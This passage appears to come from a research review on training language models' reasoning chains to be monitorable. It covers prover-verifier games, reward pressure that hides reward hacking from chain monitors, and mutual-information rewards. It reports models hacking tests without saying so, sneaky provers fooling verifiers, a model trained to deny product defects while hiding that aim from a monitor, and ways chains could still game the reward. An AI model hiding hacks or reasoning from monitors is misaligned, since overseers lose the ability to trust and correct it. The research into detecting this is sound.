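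The same swap would be a useful test of written chains, including JEPO's proof outlines, because it keeps the format but removes the relevant content. In Markovian training, a model that reads a chain swapped in from another problem should give that problem's answer.

Wei and colleagues' own method trains the vectors through a reader that can't see the question, as Viteri and colleagues do with text. It also trains them so that a decoder can recover a reference derivation. With both parts, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 63.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 37.8% for the earlier system with vectors. Hiding the question doesn't by itself train the model to supply the derivation, because the reader needs only the answer. The second part addresses this, but it requires a worked solution for every training problem, which answer-likelihood training was meant to avoid.

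## Rewarding chains for informing a reader

Hiding the question forces a model to use its chain, but the chain only has to inform the model itself. Other researchers have rewarded chains or solutions for what a separate reader could learn from them. An early version, from 2024, trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. A 2026 version rewards chains for predicting the model's own output, without using a reader in training.

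### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. At first they rewarded only correct answers. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though their answers were still correct. A small KL penalty did not prevent this.

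Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They reliably judged the starting model's solutions, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. Few other experiments on outcome rewards have measured legibility with human readers, so this is unusually direct evidence that such rewards can reduce legibility.

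Kirchner and colleagues try to keep solutions checkable by setting up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them for correctness. The prover earns reward for correct solutions with high scores in its helpful role, and for wrong solutions with high scores in its sneaky role. In each round, the researchers train the verifier on data that includes earlier provers' solutions, then train a new prover against that verifier.

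Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. For example, four solutions from the helpful prover might have V′ values of 3, 1, −1 and −3, with only the first and third correct. Their rewards are 3, −1, −1 and −1. The third solution gets no credit for being correct because its score is below average.

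Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The results depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute gave similar results, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read.

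The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and the contractors caught fewer of them, although this part of the study had design flaws. Text that persuades a small model evidently tends to persuade people too, whether or not it is right. The researchers could train the verifier to resist persuasive but wrong solutions only because they knew the correct answers.

They also define legibility by whether a reader can check a solution, regardless of how the model found it. One way they suggest to avoid the tax is to separate the reasoning chain from the proof, so that only the proof has to be checkable. That would help a reader find out whether an answer is right, but not why the model gave it.

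### How a reward can teach a chain to look good

The main objection to rewarding chains directly is that a model rewarded for its chain's appearance may learn to improve that appearance without changing its behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that GPT-4o could read the chains of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it exploiting flaws in programming tasks. This was far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. The paper is also a standard warning against training on the monitor's verdict.

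Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on the chain and was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the scoring) became 26% more common in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the chain did not mention at all rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

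In a comparable run after Google had hidden the chains, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Direct pressure is therefore a likely cause of the missing mentions in the other run, though one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a production model.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training can also put pressure on chains indirectly, when the reward depends only on the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking chains too. Safe-looking chains may also make safe outputs more likely, in which case training reinforces those chains.

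One reason OpenAI gives for not training on chains is that a model never punished for what it writes there learns that it can reason freely. The risk of training on chains depends on what the reward penalizes. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward affected word choice, but it didn't penalize a model for admitting to a hack in English.

### Mutual information with the model's own output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a reward that does not depend on a monitor's opinion. It measures how well the chain predicts what the model then does. Write O for the model's own output, which may be wrong. The mutual information between the chain and the output, given the question, is

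$$I(O;Z\mid X)=H(O\mid X)-H(O\mid X,Z)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after they read the chain. If a model answers the pen question with 8 half the time and 7 the other half, the uncertainty before reading is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the chain always reveals the answer, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If both answers are still equally likely after any chain, the mutual information is 0.

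This quantity limits how much any monitor can gain from reading chains. Suppose a monitor wants to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best possible monitor with access to the chain can beat the best one without it by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

in accuracy. If the chain carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A chain with no information about the output has none about cheating either. But a chain can contain a lot of information about the output and still reveal nothing about cheating, so mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

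The first paper added the mutual-information reward to ordinary reinforcement learning. In one of its tests, the scoring program accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and a monitor checked the chains for signs of this trick. The model learned to write working that looked genuine and then exploit the flaw. Adding the reward made the chains more open and the exploit less common.

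Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turned the idea into a separate stage of training with no reward for correct answers. For each question the model writes n chains, each followed by an output. The reward for chain i is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own chain. The second estimates how probable that output would be without knowing which chain came before it, by averaging over all n chains. (This average has the same form as JEPO's group score. JEPO raises it for the reference answer, whereas here it is subtracted, with the model's own output in place of the reference.)

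The table compares this reward with the probability of the correct answer for the pen question. In each row, the model has written two chains, the one shown and a similar one ending in 8. Each answer is one token long. Clara's and Victor's models give a probability of 0.9 to the answer in their chain and 0.05 to the other answer.

| Chain | Model's output | Probability of the correct answer, 8 | Mutual-information reward |
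|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, "20 − 12 = 7" | 7 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Victor, "vq12 rr7" | 7 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| "The answer is 7" | 7 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| Ignatius, "20 − 12 = 7" | 8 | 0.9 | 0 |

Answer-likelihood training favours Ignatius because he is usually right. The mutual-information reward favours the other three because a reader can tell from their chains what they will answer, even though the answer is wrong. Clara's correct chain also earns 0.64, so this reward doesn't make her more accurate. If both of her chains ended in 8, each would earn 0, because a reader would learn nothing new about her answer from either.

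### The full objective

Anwar and colleagues wanted to improve the least informative chains, so they maximize the average reward of the bottom 75%, subject to a limit on how far the model's behaviour can change after a given chain:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{LCVaR}_{0.75}(r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D_{\chi^2}\le\varepsilon$$

LCVaR is the name for the average over the lower tail. In practice, they cap the rewards for each question at the 75th percentile, so making the best chains even more informative earns nothing extra. The limit uses the χ² divergence, which for one chain is

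$$D_{\chi^2}=\sum_o\frac{\big(p_\theta(o\mid x,z)-p_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\big)^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)}$$

The limit is meant to discourage private codes. Suppose the starting model would answer 8 after "vq12 rr8" only 2% of the time. Training it to do so 90% of the time gives a divergence of about 39.5, far above the limit ε, which the researchers set between 0.2 and 1. The ordinary KL penalty discourages unusual chains but does not specifically penalize changes in what they mean.

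The model can still earn more reward in two ways by changing which chains it writes. It can keep its behaviour and describe it openly, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it can switch to a different kind of chain and the behaviour that goes with it, which they call replacement.

### Repairing chains that training had damaged

The researchers first damaged models' chains in three ways, then tried to repair them. In the first test, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains and scored them by the geometric mean of Emmons and colleagues' coverage and legibility grades, which runs from 0 to 4. The table gives results for ε = 1, with scores and lengths measured on GPQA Diamond.

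| Model | Chain score | Median length, tokens | Correct on GPQA Diamond | Correct on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.79 | 881 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| Original, after the new training | 3.84 | 1,269 | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| Compressed | 3.48 | 261 | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, after the new training | 3.66 | 384 | 46.6% | 64.2% |

The new training recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the saving in length. It recovered only 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. Accuracy did not fall. The drawback was longer chains, as even the original model's chains grew by 44% for a gain of only 0.05 in score.

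Some of the recovery may come just from longer chains. Halfway through compression, the model's GPQA chains had a median of 367 tokens and scored 3.62, close to the repaired model's 384 tokens and 3.66. On MMLU-Pro, the two models' chains were almost equal in length and score, and on AIME the halfway model scored slightly higher with slightly shorter chains. A developer could therefore have achieved about the same result by compressing less.

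The second test is stronger because the model had learned to hide its cheating. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code that passed two visible tests while a monitor read its chains for signs of cheating. The model learned to hack the tests, writing code that passed the visible ones but failed the full set, without saying so in its chains.

| Model | Hacks | Correct code | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
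|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the χ² limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the limit (ε = 0.4) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit in place, undetected hacks fell from 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model hacking less often, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

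Anwar and colleagues checked how the behaviour had changed by giving the repaired model's chains to the unrepaired model. With those chains, the unrepaired model wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% with its own chains and 48.2% for the repaired model. The unrepaired model could already follow an honest plan, and training had made such plans more common. Replacing hacks with honest solutions in this way depends on the starting model. A model with no honest solution to switch to would have to reveal its hacks or stay uninformative.

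The third test used a customer-support model from work by Haskins and colleagues. Training on invented documents had taught GPT-OSS-120B to deny product defects and to hide this intention from a monitor. Its chains typically noted the lack of a public advisory about the defect and concluded that the answer was no. After repair, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases with a real defect, though this varied a lot between runs. The monitor caught 93.1% of denials, up from 39.5%.

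### Models whose chains were not damaged

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, on harmful requests without first damaging its chains. They cut each chain at many points, had the model continue from each cut, and asked monitors to predict whether the response would be safe. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the scores for a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

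| Test set | Unsafe responses | Monitor (Qwen3.5-35B) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The gains appeared at almost every point in the chain, so a verdict in the last sentence can't explain all of them. But the monitor also saw the request. If training made the model more consistent in which requests it refused, the monitor's predictions could improve even if the chains became no more informative. Testing a monitor on the requests alone would measure this effect.

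The evidence that answers came to rely more on the chain is weaker. The researchers looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points. On GPQA Diamond, the share of the original model's chains with at least one such stretch rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error. On ethical questions with a cue pointing to one answer, the share rose from 24% to 32% for a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, but its chains also grew from 35 sentences to 78. After twice as much training, the chains averaged 135 sentences, and the researchers chose the earlier version after seeing this. Yu and colleagues' reward for causal importance targets this kind of reliance more directly.

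### Whether the information reward avoids the objection

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, an online summary of the paper, Bakker and Anwar (2026) argue that the method avoids training against a monitor because it uses neither a monitor nor labels for bad behaviour. This is an advantage. In the Gemini run, the pressure on the chain made admissions of hacking less common, whereas under the information reward, a model that announces a hack and then carries it out can receive as much reward as one that describes an honest solution and then writes it.

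The reward still acts on the chain, so training could teach the model to control what it reveals. The researchers checked this with CoT-Control, a test from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that measures how well models follow instructions about what to write in their chains. The compressed model's length-adjusted compliance rate was 6.1% before the new training and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on ε, so the repair added little control. Later training might add more, since Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase control.

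A more immediate weakness is that a chain can earn reward by restating the answer. In the pen example, "The answer is 7" gets the highest reward, and the χ² limit does not prevent it, because the starting model already answers 7 after reading that sentence. In the first paper, Anwar and colleagues reported that they had not seen chains simply copy the output, and suggested that this is because the model's output is not fully determined while it writes the chain. That argument is reasonable for a long program but weak for a one-word answer, which can be determined in the last line of the chain.

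In the customer-support test, all ten published chains from the repaired model end with "Final answer: yes", with some variation in capitalization. They also cite the internal evidence of a defect, so they do more than restate the answer, and the original model's chains usually named the answer too. But a stated answer makes this monitor's task much easier, because it has to find both knowledge of the defect and a plan to deny it. Some of the rise to 93.1% could come from chains that state the denial more plainly without giving more of the reasons for it. Deleting the stated answer before the monitor reads the chain, as Yu and colleagues did in their sufficiency test, would separate the effect of plainer denials from that of fuller reasons.

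For long outputs, a chain can earn the reward with trivial details, because it only has to distinguish its own output from the others in the group. Suppose eight chains for a programming task each include a different variable name from their own program, and this makes each program 1,000 times as likely after its own chain as after any other. Before division by length, every chain earns 2.07, close to the maximum of ln 8, or 2.08, for a group of eight, even if no chain includes whether its program cheats.

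The χ² limit makes private codes harder to establish, but it helps preserve only the meanings that the starting model already has. If o3 went through this training, "watchers" could keep its special sense, because the reference model would share it. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a chain means what it appears to mean. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by announcing a hack before every honest solution and an honest solution before every hack. The limit would discourage a model from learning this reversal but would not correct a model that started with it.

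The reward also does little to encourage a model to mention a deciding fact that is already in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues' loan model almost always followed its nationality rule, so its recommendation on any one application hardly varied. Someone who knew the application and how the model usually behaved could predict the output without the chain, so the chain could add almost no information. A chain that stated the rule would therefore earn about the same reward as one that cited job security.
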